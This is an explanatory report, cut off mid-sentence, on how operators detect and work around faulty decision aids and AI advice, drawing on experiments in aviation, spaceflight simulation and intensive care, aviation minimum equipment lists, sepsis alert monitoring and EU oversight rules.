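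*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested whether explaining an AI's uncertainty helps. About 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of how certain the AI was, an explanation of its answer or no explanation. All three groups reported relying on the AI about equally, averaging 32 to 34 on a scale from 10 to 50, and were equally confident in their own decisions. In every group, people felt more confident when the AI was more certain, but as in the 2024 experiment, additional information about that certainty changed little. These results are self-reported, so they don't show how well people told right advice from wrong.

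### Learning from experience

Operators who get feedback can learn for themselves how reliable an aid is, but this takes time. Suppose an aid has been right in 90 of 100 cases when a fault reduces its reliability to 70%. After another 50 cases, an operator who judges it by its whole record will still estimate its reliability at about 83%. An operator who considers only the last 20 cases will catch up sooner, but the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, so this operator will sometimes infer a fault when there is none.

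A warning at the moment of the change avoids this dilemma because the operator then knows to disregard the old record and start again. The warning can do this even without a percentage.

Some patterns are hard to learn from feedback. After each scenario, Woroch and colleagues showed the volunteers every route's score and which routes the software had recommended. Volunteers who did not know the rule still rated the software almost the same whether it was reliable or not. They had only eight scenarios with recommendations, and would have had to notice that reliability depended on the combination of algorithm and flight direction.

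People may also give errors more weight than successes. This could be why Skitka's students underestimated the monitor, though the initial warning may also have lowered their estimates. According to a study that Kennedy and colleagues cite, trust falls more after errors on tasks that people consider easy than after errors on difficult ones. In another study, drivers received traffic information that was 100%, 71% or 43% accurate. Their trust fell when the information was wrong and recovered when later information was right.

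Trust can recover only if people keep using the aid, or at least keep looking at its advice. Woroch and colleagues note that people who lose trust may switch an aid off and then get no further evidence that it works. They prevented their volunteers from switching it off. In real work, too strong a warning could make operators stop looking at a planner, and they then wouldn't discover that its distances are still accurate.

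People can also keep trusting a system after it makes errors. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that users may blame a failure on temporary outside causes, which makes them slower to stop relying on the system. The pilots who blamed the airport's surveillance system when an aircraft was missing from their map are an example.

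Simply receiving advice from an aid may also raise people's confidence in it. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to do a task with or without advice from a generative AI. Those who received advice were more confident in the AI afterwards than before. The increase depended on whether they had seen the advice, not on how much they had relied on it. An initial warning may therefore wear off as people get used to an aid, even if they learn nothing new about its accuracy.

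### Trust ratings and actual use

Researchers often judge a warning by asking people afterwards how much they trust the aid. These ratings can be only weakly related to whether people use the aid, even though Lee and See report that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simulator: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling radio communications. They could hand over any of these to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted because their performance had dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two. A questionnaire at the start measured the aviators' general tendency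 to trust automation, and another after each trial measured their trust in this system.

Aviators who generally trusted automation more also gave this system higher ratings. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they used the automation, and its reliability made no significant difference either. Use varied with the task and the workload. The aviators switched on the automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

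The study can't rule out a moderate link between trust and use, because with only 17 people completing the questionnaire once, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The aviators also had reason to use the automation. Their scores went up by about one point for every additional 10% of the time they used it, and someone with four tasks may well be better off with automation that is 70% reliable than with none.

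Other evidence suggests that warnings and errors affect people's stated trust more than their reliance. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations. In the only one that deliberately introduced errors, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, people's trust in the AI fell modestly and their reliance fell even less. In another, describing a decision as high-risk also affected stated trust more than reliance. The gap was wider among Skitka's students, who underestimated the monitor but still obeyed most of its wrong instructions.

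A drop in trust after a warning shows that people took in the warning, but not that they will catch more errors. A warning may also have worked even if average trust stays the same. Operators may trust the aid less where it is weak and more where it is strong, and these changes can cancel out in a single rating of the whole system.

### Which warnings improve discrimination

The most effective warnings in these experiments connected the aid's errors to something people could see when they made a decision. The volunteers rerouting flights could see the direction of the traffic and the name of the algorithm. The students choosing vehicles could see that a symbol was missing from a graph, although they didn't use this as much as they could have. General disclaimers, overall percentages and explanations of why an aid makes errors don't help people tell one recommendation from another, so people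 can respond only by accepting more or less of everything. Confidence information is specific to each recommendation, but people mostly respond to it in the same way unless low confidence means the advice is probably wrong.

When operators don't have time to check every recommendation, telling them what kind of errors the automation makes can help much more than telling them only how often it is wrong. Suppose a planner recommends 100 routes, of which 20 are wrong, and an astronaut can check 30. If the astronaut knows only the error rate and picks 30 routes at random, they will find about six of the errors. If the astronaut also knows that the fault affects slopes, and 16 of the wrong routes are among the 30 steepest, checking those 30 will find 16 errors. The astronaut can then accept most of the other 70 routes with more confidence, since only four of them are wrong.

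This advantage depends on the warning being correct. If the fault affected loose soil instead, the astronaut would check the wrong routes and be too confident about the rest. Engineers who are unsure which cases a fault affects should say so, and give operators another way to check the aid's output, such as a second source or the calculation behind each recommendation. Márquez's announcement was between a general warning and a precise rule, because she told people that the cost functions were faulty but left them to work out from her graphs what this meant for a particular route.

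## Arranging the aid so that operators can work around its faults

Operators who know that an aid is faulty still need a way to work without the faulty part. An astronaut who has heard that the planner's oxygen figures for slopes are wrong can do little about it if the screen shows only a finished route and its total oxygen use. Designers can change how much of the work the aid does, what operators see before they decide, and whether the aid recommends an option. Each change has a drawback, usually extra time or effort.

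### How much the aid does

Many human-factors researchers believe that the more an aid does, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Operators who leave most of a task to an aid have less to do in normal conditions, but they lose track of the situation and get out of practice, so they find it harder to take over when it fails.

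Researchers compare aids by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation (DOA) if it does more of the work within a stage or continues into a later one. For example, medical software that diagnoses an illness and recommends a treatment has a higher DOA than software that only diagnoses.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for the effect on a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are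 opposite.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped until the aid broke down, and then people did worse. The results for workload and situation awareness were borderline even in one-sided tests.

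The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing aids that only supply information with aids that also choose an action. The correlation was 0.68 while the aid worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that operators are most vulnerable once an aid chooses the action for them. But only two of the six experiments seem to have contributed to the −0.90, and one of those two suggests that operators are most vulnerable at a different stage.

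In that experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a part such as a valve failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the system by hand during the one-minute repair. One group had no aid. The second group's aid diagnosed the problem, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the student approved. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis.

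The most automated aid helped most while it worked. Students using it ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for students using the other two aids, and they also kept the oxygen level in range for longer. In the last part of the experiment, everyone worked without an aid. Students who had used the most automated one then controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start, while the other students had improved. No group became worse at diagnosing problems. So the students got worse only at the skill they had stopped practising, and an aid that chose actions without carrying them out did not have this effect.

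The aids also gave one wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed problems accepted it, as did seven of the 14 whose aid also listed actions and five of the 14 with the most automated aid. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same problem correctly. Even the aid that only diagnosed problems therefore misled many students who could probably have diagnosed this one correctly themselves.

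With 14 students per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of around 50 percentage points, so the degree of automation may still affect whether people follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was.

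Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on these readings than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been.

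Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis this time. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three, for instance, said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Access to the raw data therefore lets operators catch an error but doesn't ensure that they take in what they look at.

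Seeing the aid fail helped more. All 88 students had received the same warning, but half had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. The students who had seen the early failure gradually regained trust in the aid as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost every necessary reading.

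#### Does the effect hold for experts?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation to test the plant's pressure relief system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the problem no worse than those with less, and their situation awareness was better on one measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

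Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the study did not test what happens when the aid gives wrong instructions. They also object that the situation awareness measure was based on asking crews which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. The study did not include routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and it may have had too few crews to detect an effect. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch when the system did more.

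The objection about the valve seems decisive for anyone designing around a faulty aid, because the nuclear experiment did not include one. However, it does not answer Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about the earlier evidence. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis the participants were students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how relevant the effect is to complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and argued that complex systems are too unpredictable for this kind of forecast, so researchers should develop design principles from observation instead.

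This evidence also differs from the case of an announced fault because the meta-analysis measured how people coped when an aid suddenly stopped working. Operators who know about a fault can prepare for it, so each failure may do less damage, but they will probably encounter failures more often. If a more automated aid saves 40 seconds whenever it works and loses 200 seconds whenever it fails, it saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than one case in six. A mature aid should easily stay below that rate, but one with a known error in its formulas might not.

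Designers can reduce automation just for the tasks the aid gets wrong. For example, a planner with wrong oxygen figures for slopes could still propose routes across flat ground and leave the astronaut to draw the uphill sections.

### What operators see before they decide

Designers can also show operators the conditions that a recommendation depends on. Unlike the aid's confidence or reasoning, these conditions are part of the task, and designers can display them without knowing how the aid works internally.

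In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this with simulated Mars landings. People recruited online played the commander of an orbiting spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory or abort. They studied six charts of the trajectory's speed, heating and other properties, and made an initial decision. They then saw a scripted recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer" and made a final decision. Each person did this ten times.

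Before the charts, some participants saw three screens about the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each, and a control group saw none. Participants who saw the screens also judged whether conditions were safe enough to land, and then saw the adviser's assessment. In every group, some people had to rate each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain.

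In the first phase, 90 people worked with an adviser that was always right, so agreeing with it meant being correct. Before people saw its recommendation, their own judgement typically matched it in 60–85% of cases without the extra screens and 80–95% with them. After seeing it, people in every group agreed with it in about 90% of cases on average. The screens had improved people's own judgement but hardly affected the final result, because people without them could follow the adviser.

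In the second phase, another 90 people had an adviser that was right in only 60% of cases. It went wrong in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose. The screens mattered more in this phase. The share of wrong recommendations that people accepted fell significantly, towards 40%, while the share of right ones they accepted appeared to rise towards 100%. Overall agreement with the adviser did not change significantly, because these two changes partly cancel out.

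The extra screens also made the task more demanding. They did not significantly change people's trust in the adviser's capabilities, even though people followed less of its wrong advice. Rating the six charts had no significant effect on agreement with the adviser in either phase.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the screens helped people recognise when the adviser was wrong. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the study, adds that participants could pinpoint the adviser's limits. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because participants received no feedback during the ten decisions and so couldn't learn from outcomes when the adviser failed. They may instead have judged the landings better themselves and rejected advice that contradicted their own view. That would also be useful, but it wouldn't help them predict the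 adviser's next mistake.

The screens also gave people an extra piece of correct advice on top of the background information, because the adviser's judgement of the conditions was always right, even in the phase where its recommendations were often wrong. Everyone who had the screens saw them before the recommendation. The experiment therefore supports showing operators the relevant conditions, but it doesn't establish that they have to see them first.

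A follow-up study, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), compared the screens with explanations. It reused results from the 60% adviser and added two groups, for a total of 180 people. One new group saw a one-sentence explanation of each recommendation, and the other saw both the explanation and the screens.

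People's final decisions were right about 70% of the time without the screens or the explanations, and about 80% of the time with either or both. However, people who had only the explanations changed their answers to match the adviser slightly more often. This could be a problem if the fault were harder to detect. In the experiment, the explanation for a wrong recommendation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted it, so a careful reader could spot the mistake. A real aid might justify a wrong recommendation much more convincingly.

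Both kinds of help slowed decisions, though having to rate the six charts added more time than either. Srivastava and Feigh argue that showing the conditions may take fewer resources than generating explanations, because the aid already uses this information. For a known fault, designers could start by showing the information that indicates when the fault matters. For example, if the oxygen figures are wrong on slopes, the astronaut needs to see how steep each part of the route is.

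### Recommending an option or helping operators find one

An aid can also highlight useful information without recommending anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a study of 32 professional pilots. They flew a simulated airliner and had to choose another airport when they could not continue to their destination. A tablet showed them a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway details, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

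The most informative scenario for faulty advice began when a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The aid recommended Hanover, but it didn't account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there, and Hanover was running out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid ignored anything not in the table, but the pilots had to work out for themselves that traffic was the missing factor that mattered.

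Eight pilots used each version of the aid. The last column shows how many chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | What it does | Overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Shows the information in an emergency | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Ranks the airports in an emergency and recommends up to three | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlights possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, but recommends none | 4 of 8 |
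| Both | Highlights problems during normal flight and recommends airports in an emergency | 3 of 8 |

Pilots given only recommendations overlooked the traffic significantly more often than those given the plain table. Two of the eight did consider the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to weigh the options themselves.

The case for continuous support is less certain. If continuous support and recommendations were equally likely to mislead pilots, a gap of six to four or larger in the same direction would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The experiment shows that recommendations can stop experts from thinking about what an aid leaves out, but it does not show that removing recommendations solves this.

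Highlighting can also influence people. The aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore although they considered the runway perfectly usable. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Designers who want to warn operators about a fault should therefore not use the same colour for trivial problems.

Recommendations saved less time than they could have, because the pilots had to check them. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, pilots with any of the three more helpful versions decided about 85 to 120 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, and recommendations alone gave the smallest advantage. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was only borderline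 significant. Many of them had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

This preparation was less useful when circumstances changed. The pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure, and had to reorient themselves because the aircraft had moved on. In the Hamburg scenario, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

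Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them, such as the minimum fuel left on arrival, and see how the ranking changed. They did this in at least five of the 48 decisions. Some edited the criteria to get the aid to recommend the airport they preferred, then took the recommendation as confirmation. This is weak reassurance if they had removed every criterion that counted against that airport. But one pilot reconsidered when he could not get the aid to recommend his preferred airport.

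Afterwards, the pilots asked more about what the aid's figures included than about how it worked. Seventeen wanted to know what it took into account, such as whether the fuel figure already allowed for the final reserve, while only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers should focus on the hardest part of the operator's job, which for these pilots was gathering information quickly, and treat recommendations as an optional check near the end. That suggestion goes beyond what they tested. The pilots also worked alone, while an airliner normally has a second pilot who might have thought of the traffic.

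### A checklist for an aid known to be faulty

The checklist below applies these findings to a planner whose oxygen figures are wrong on slopes.

| What to do | With the route planner | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw data visible | Show the oxygen gauge and the steepness of the ground beside the planner's figures | Experiments, with mixed results. Information about conditions helped in the Mars landings, but some of Manzey and colleagues' students looked at the right readings without taking them in. |
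| Let operators alter a solution and see the effect | Let the astronaut move part of the route around a hill and watch the figures change | Mostly argument. Some of Zhang and colleagues' pilots made good use of criteria they could edit, but no group had recommendations without this option. |
| Show which outputs the fault affects | Mark the oxygen figures for uphill sections as unreliable and leave the distances unmarked | Mostly argument. Volunteers rerouting flights did better under a heavy workload when they knew where the software was weak, but they learned this from a rule, not from marks on the screen. |
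| Leave the affected choices to the operator | Let the planner propose routes on flat ground only | Argument from experiments on aids that broke down without warning |
| Let operators see the fault during training | Include practice walks on which the planner gets the oxygen wrong | Experiment. Students who had seen one wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another. |

Letting operators alter a solution has a drawback, because the aid updates the figures on the screen with the same faulty formula. The earlier planner counts 1 unit of oxygen per metre on the flat and 1.5 uphill, where the correct figure is 2.5. Suppose the astronaut replaces a 200 m detour on the flat with a 100 m climb. The screen shows a saving of 50 units, but the climb really uses 50 units more than the detour. An astronaut who keeps adjusting the route to bring the total down will be drawn towards climbs, where the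 planner underestimates oxygen use.

Designers can reduce this risk by showing how many metres of each kind of ground a route contains, since the fault doesn't affect those figures. They could also let the astronaut change the uphill cost. If the detour is better at both 2.1 and 2.5 units per metre, the astronaut can take it without knowing which figure is right.

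## Deciding whether faulty advice should stay in use under human oversight

Better displays can make a faulty aid easier to work around, but someone, such as a hospital manager or a flight director, still has to decide whether people should use it at all. To decide, they need to know how well people perform with the aid when it works, with the aid when it is degraded, and without it.

### When a degraded aid is worth keeping

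Suppose a team gets 90% of cases right with a sound aid, 60% with a degraded one and 80% with no aid. If the aid is degraded in a share q of cases, a team that always uses it has an accuracy, in percent, of

90(1 − q) + 60q = 90 − 30q

Always using the aid raises the team's average score above its unaided 80% only if q, the share of cases in which the aid is degraded, is less than a third. A sound aid adds 10 points to the unaided score and a degraded one subtracts 20, so there must be more than two sound cases for every degraded one.

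The answer changes if the team knows when the aid is degraded, because they can then switch it off and get 80% of those cases right instead of 60%.

| Share of cases with a degraded aid | Always use it | Never use it | Switch it off when degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 80% | 89% |
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 85% |

People should stop using an aid that is degraded half the time if nobody can tell when it is degraded, but keep it if somebody can. The detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the aid is degraded in 20% of cases, and a monitoring system switches it off in 70% of those cases but also in 10% of the cases where it is working properly. The team then gets 86% right, which is half the improvement perfect detection would bring.

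The unaided score should come from people who have been using the aid, because they may be out of practice. If their unaided accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, always using the aid is more accurate than working without it until the aid is degraded in two thirds of cases. The aid looks more worth keeping only because people have become less accurate without it, so restoring their skills may be better than keeping the aid.

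These figures weight all errors equally. Suppose the team is monitoring hospital patients, and missing an emergency is ten times as bad as calling a doctor unnecessarily. The table shows the errors in 100 cases, of which 30 are emergencies. Harm is the number of unnecessary calls plus ten times the number of missed emergencies.

| | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary calls | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
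| Sound aid | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| No aid | 2 | 18 | 38 |
| Degraded aid, risk estimates too low | 24 | 16 | 256 |
| Degraded aid, risk estimates too high | 1 | 39 | 49 |

The team gets 60 of the 100 cases right with either degraded aid. If the fault makes the estimates too low, however, always using the aid does less harm than never using it only if the aid is degraded in fewer than about 8% of cases. If the fault makes the estimates too high, that threshold is about 63%. A manager who knows only the accuracy figures would set the threshold at 33% for both faults, and so would keep using the aid that estimates too low when it is degraded in between about 8% and 33% of cases, where never using it would do less harm.

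### Testing people with good, mediocre and poor advice

The accuracy figures have to come from tests with people, because the aid's own accuracy doesn't show what people will do with its advice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published a large test of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10.

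Morey and colleagues always showed participants the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They tested adding AI predictions, AI annotations, both or neither. The predictions estimated, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency care, and the annotations marked the data relevant to the patient's condition.

Participants performed better when they were more concerned about emergency patients and less concerned about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

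These percentages describe how well participants separated the two kinds of patient, not how many cases they got right. Suppose that without AI, people rate emergencies 3 points higher than other patients on average. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% would close it, and a loss of 120% would leave people slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

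The harm from the worst predictions was therefore nearly twice the benefit from the best ones. If an AI gave only these two kinds of prediction, the harm and benefit would cancel out on this measure when about 36% were misleading. This is only a rough guide, because most real predictions fall between the two and the measure doesn't account for missed emergencies being worse than false alarms.

Adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though they could have helped participants notice when a prediction didn't fit the patient. On their own, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), people followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the explanatory data did not support it.

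Neither the participants nor the AI did better in every case. The AI had trouble with some cases that people working alone found easy, so in principle people could have corrected it. But they misjudged these cases when they saw the AI's misleading predictions. Further analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, and that participants were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The ratings are consistent with this, but they are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

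A more recent trial also found that misleading explanations do harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned AI explanations to 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But if correct explanations add nothing, even a few misleading ones are a reason to remove the explanations altogether.

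#### How far the nursing results apply

Most participants in the Ohio State study were undergraduates who took part through a course activity. Experienced nurses might be better at noticing that a prediction is wrong. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, and Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But the study had only 12 nurses, which is too few to settle this. If a misleading prediction had fooled six of them, the true share of similar nurses who would be fooled could be from about 21% to 79%.

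The setting also differed from a ward because participants judged historical cases from a screen and could not examine the patient or watch what happened next. The study is therefore a strong reason for a hospital to test its own staff, but their losses may differ in size.

#### Three rules for testing

Morey and colleagues recommend that organisations test the AI together with the people who will use it, including in difficult cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They advise against relying on fixing each fault that a test reveals, because no test finds every fault and a fix can introduce new ones. They consider it more important to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

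Researchers should report results separately for each level of AI performance, because an average can hide a drop in accuracy when the aid is degraded. In the earlier example, if the aid were degraded in 10% of cases, average accuracy would be 87%, above the unaided 80%, even though accuracy in the degraded cases would be only 60%.

Testing with mediocre advice helps a manager decide when to switch an aid off. Suppose a team scores 90% with good advice, 77% with mediocre advice and 60% with poor advice. The manager should withdraw the aid before its advice becomes mediocre, because the team scores higher than 77% without it. If the team scored 85% with mediocre advice, the aid could stay in use for longer. The manager couldn't tell these cases apart by testing only good and poor advice.

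Morey and colleagues call their approach Joint Activity Testing. They admit that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone and takes considerable expertise. Most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, enough to reveal a collapse like the one in the nursing study but often too few to locate a switch-off point precisely.

### Flying with broken equipment

In aviation, a formal document called a minimum equipment list sets out which items on an aircraft may be out of order during a flight, and under what conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), explains that not every item is necessary for every flight. An aircraft can fly without working de-icing equipment if it will not meet icing conditions, or without a landing light if it will not fly at night.

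Specialists draw up a master list for each type of aircraft, showing which items may be broken when it flies. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never more lenient. The FAA must approve the airline's list. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work. An entry can require maintenance staff to do something before the flight, such as disconnect the broken item, or require the crew to follow a special procedure. It also sets a deadline for the repair. US regulations, published in the eCFR, require the aircraft's records to describe the fault so that the pilot knows about it.

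Since the airline and the FAA agree on these conditions in advance, a crew under pressure to depart doesn't have to work out whether a fault is acceptable. The list can also require the crew to treat a working item as broken until mechanics repair another item. A similar rule would be useful for a route planner whose figures still look reliable after its map has proved wrong.

However, these lists are designed for equipment that has stopped working properly, and a decision aid can give wrong advice while working exactly as designed. The FAA faced this problem with navigation databases, which store the locations of runways and routes for an aircraft's computer. The FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List Policy Letter 98, Revision 1, Navigation Databases* (2017) explains that from 1999, airlines could use the lists to keep flying with an out-of-date database for up to ten days, with one ten-day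 extension, provided they verified the data before each flight.

In 2017 the FAA removed this permission from the lists because an outdated database that still runs does not count as "inoperative". It did not ban the use of old data. The FAA's *Updated Information on Navigation Database Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL) Relief* advised airlines to compare the database with current charts before departure, and said crews should not use it for the flight if the charts for the planned route had changed.

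This is a good model for handling a known fault in a decision aid, because it depends on whether the fault affects the task. A database with errors elsewhere in the country may be adequate for today's route. Old data still limited which navigation procedures an aircraft could fly. But the change also removed the repair deadline that came with the lists, and without a deadline, a temporary workaround can easily become permanent.

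An organisation could write a similar entry for its own faulty aid. The table has an example for a moonwalk-planning aid whose oxygen figures are wrong on slopes.

| Part of the entry | Example from aviation | Possible entry for the route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Flights without a landing light, but only by day | Routes on flat ground only |
| Check before use | Compare the navigation database with current charts | Check the steepness of the whole route on a separate map |
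| What to disable | Disconnect or secure the broken item | Hide the oxygen figures for slopes |
| Procedure during use | Follow the crew procedure for the missing item | Compare the gauge with the planned figure at every stop |
| Deadline | Ten days, with one extension | Two more walks, then repair or withdraw the planner |

Hiding the faulty figures may be worthwhile even if the astronaut already knows they are wrong, because the nursing study suggests that a prominent prediction can influence people even when the other information on the screen contradicts it. An equipment list works only if engineers know which conditions the fault affects. If an AI's errors follow no known pattern, nobody can specify when its advice is safe to use, so the choice is between monitoring it closely and withdrawing it.

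### Noticing that an aid has become worse

An aid can also become less suitable while in use because conditions change. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the software's alerts. Nurses had reported too many of them.

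In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' reports matched a real change. They compared two single weeks, one three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and one three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

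Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. Even so, staff had to handle many more alerts at a difficult time, and the responses hospitals had designed for bacterial sepsis may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

Other evidence suggests that the model was weak anyway. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, cites an independent evaluation in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients would get 33 correct alerts and about 242 false ones. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), which tested the first version in two county emergency departments, found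 that it missed too many cases to be useful. Random alerts would have identified patients without sepsis about as well.

A hospital can count alerts immediately, but it may take weeks to find out which were right. The share of patients with alerts had been stable at 9–10% for eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. If the hospitals had agreed to review the model whenever this share exceeded 12%, the average figures would have triggered a review in the week beginning 14 days after the first case, when the share reached 15%. Such a rule would detect a change but not whether the advice had become worse, so the hospital would still need someone to investigate, with the authority to switch the alerts off quickly.

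Some aids can withhold individual predictions. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data are unlike those it can handle reliably, for example because too many values are missing. This is an automatic version of switching the aid off when it is degraded. The check can catch unfamiliar patients, but probably not a wrong formula that affects familiar ones. Similarly, if a planner underestimated the oxygen needed for every climb, this kind of check would not flag an ordinary hill.

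#### Running an aid in the background

An organisation that withdraws an aid can keep it running without showing its predictions to staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls this silent deployment and explains that it can show how accurate a model is for local patients and particular groups among them. Local checks matter because, as *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (2026) reports, an AI's performance during development doesn't reliably predict its performance in hospitals.

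Accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see the predictions, because the predictions change what staff do. In the two county emergency departments, for example, alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and tests, which could have affected the model's later scores. Silent deployment, in which staff do not see the predictions, avoids this problem.

A silent trial can't show whether people will use the advice well, though. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* cites a study in which the clinical benefits of AI tools depended mainly on how usable they were and how well they fitted into nurses' work, not on their accuracy. After a successful silent trial, a hospital should therefore test how staff use the aid before restoring it.

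### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

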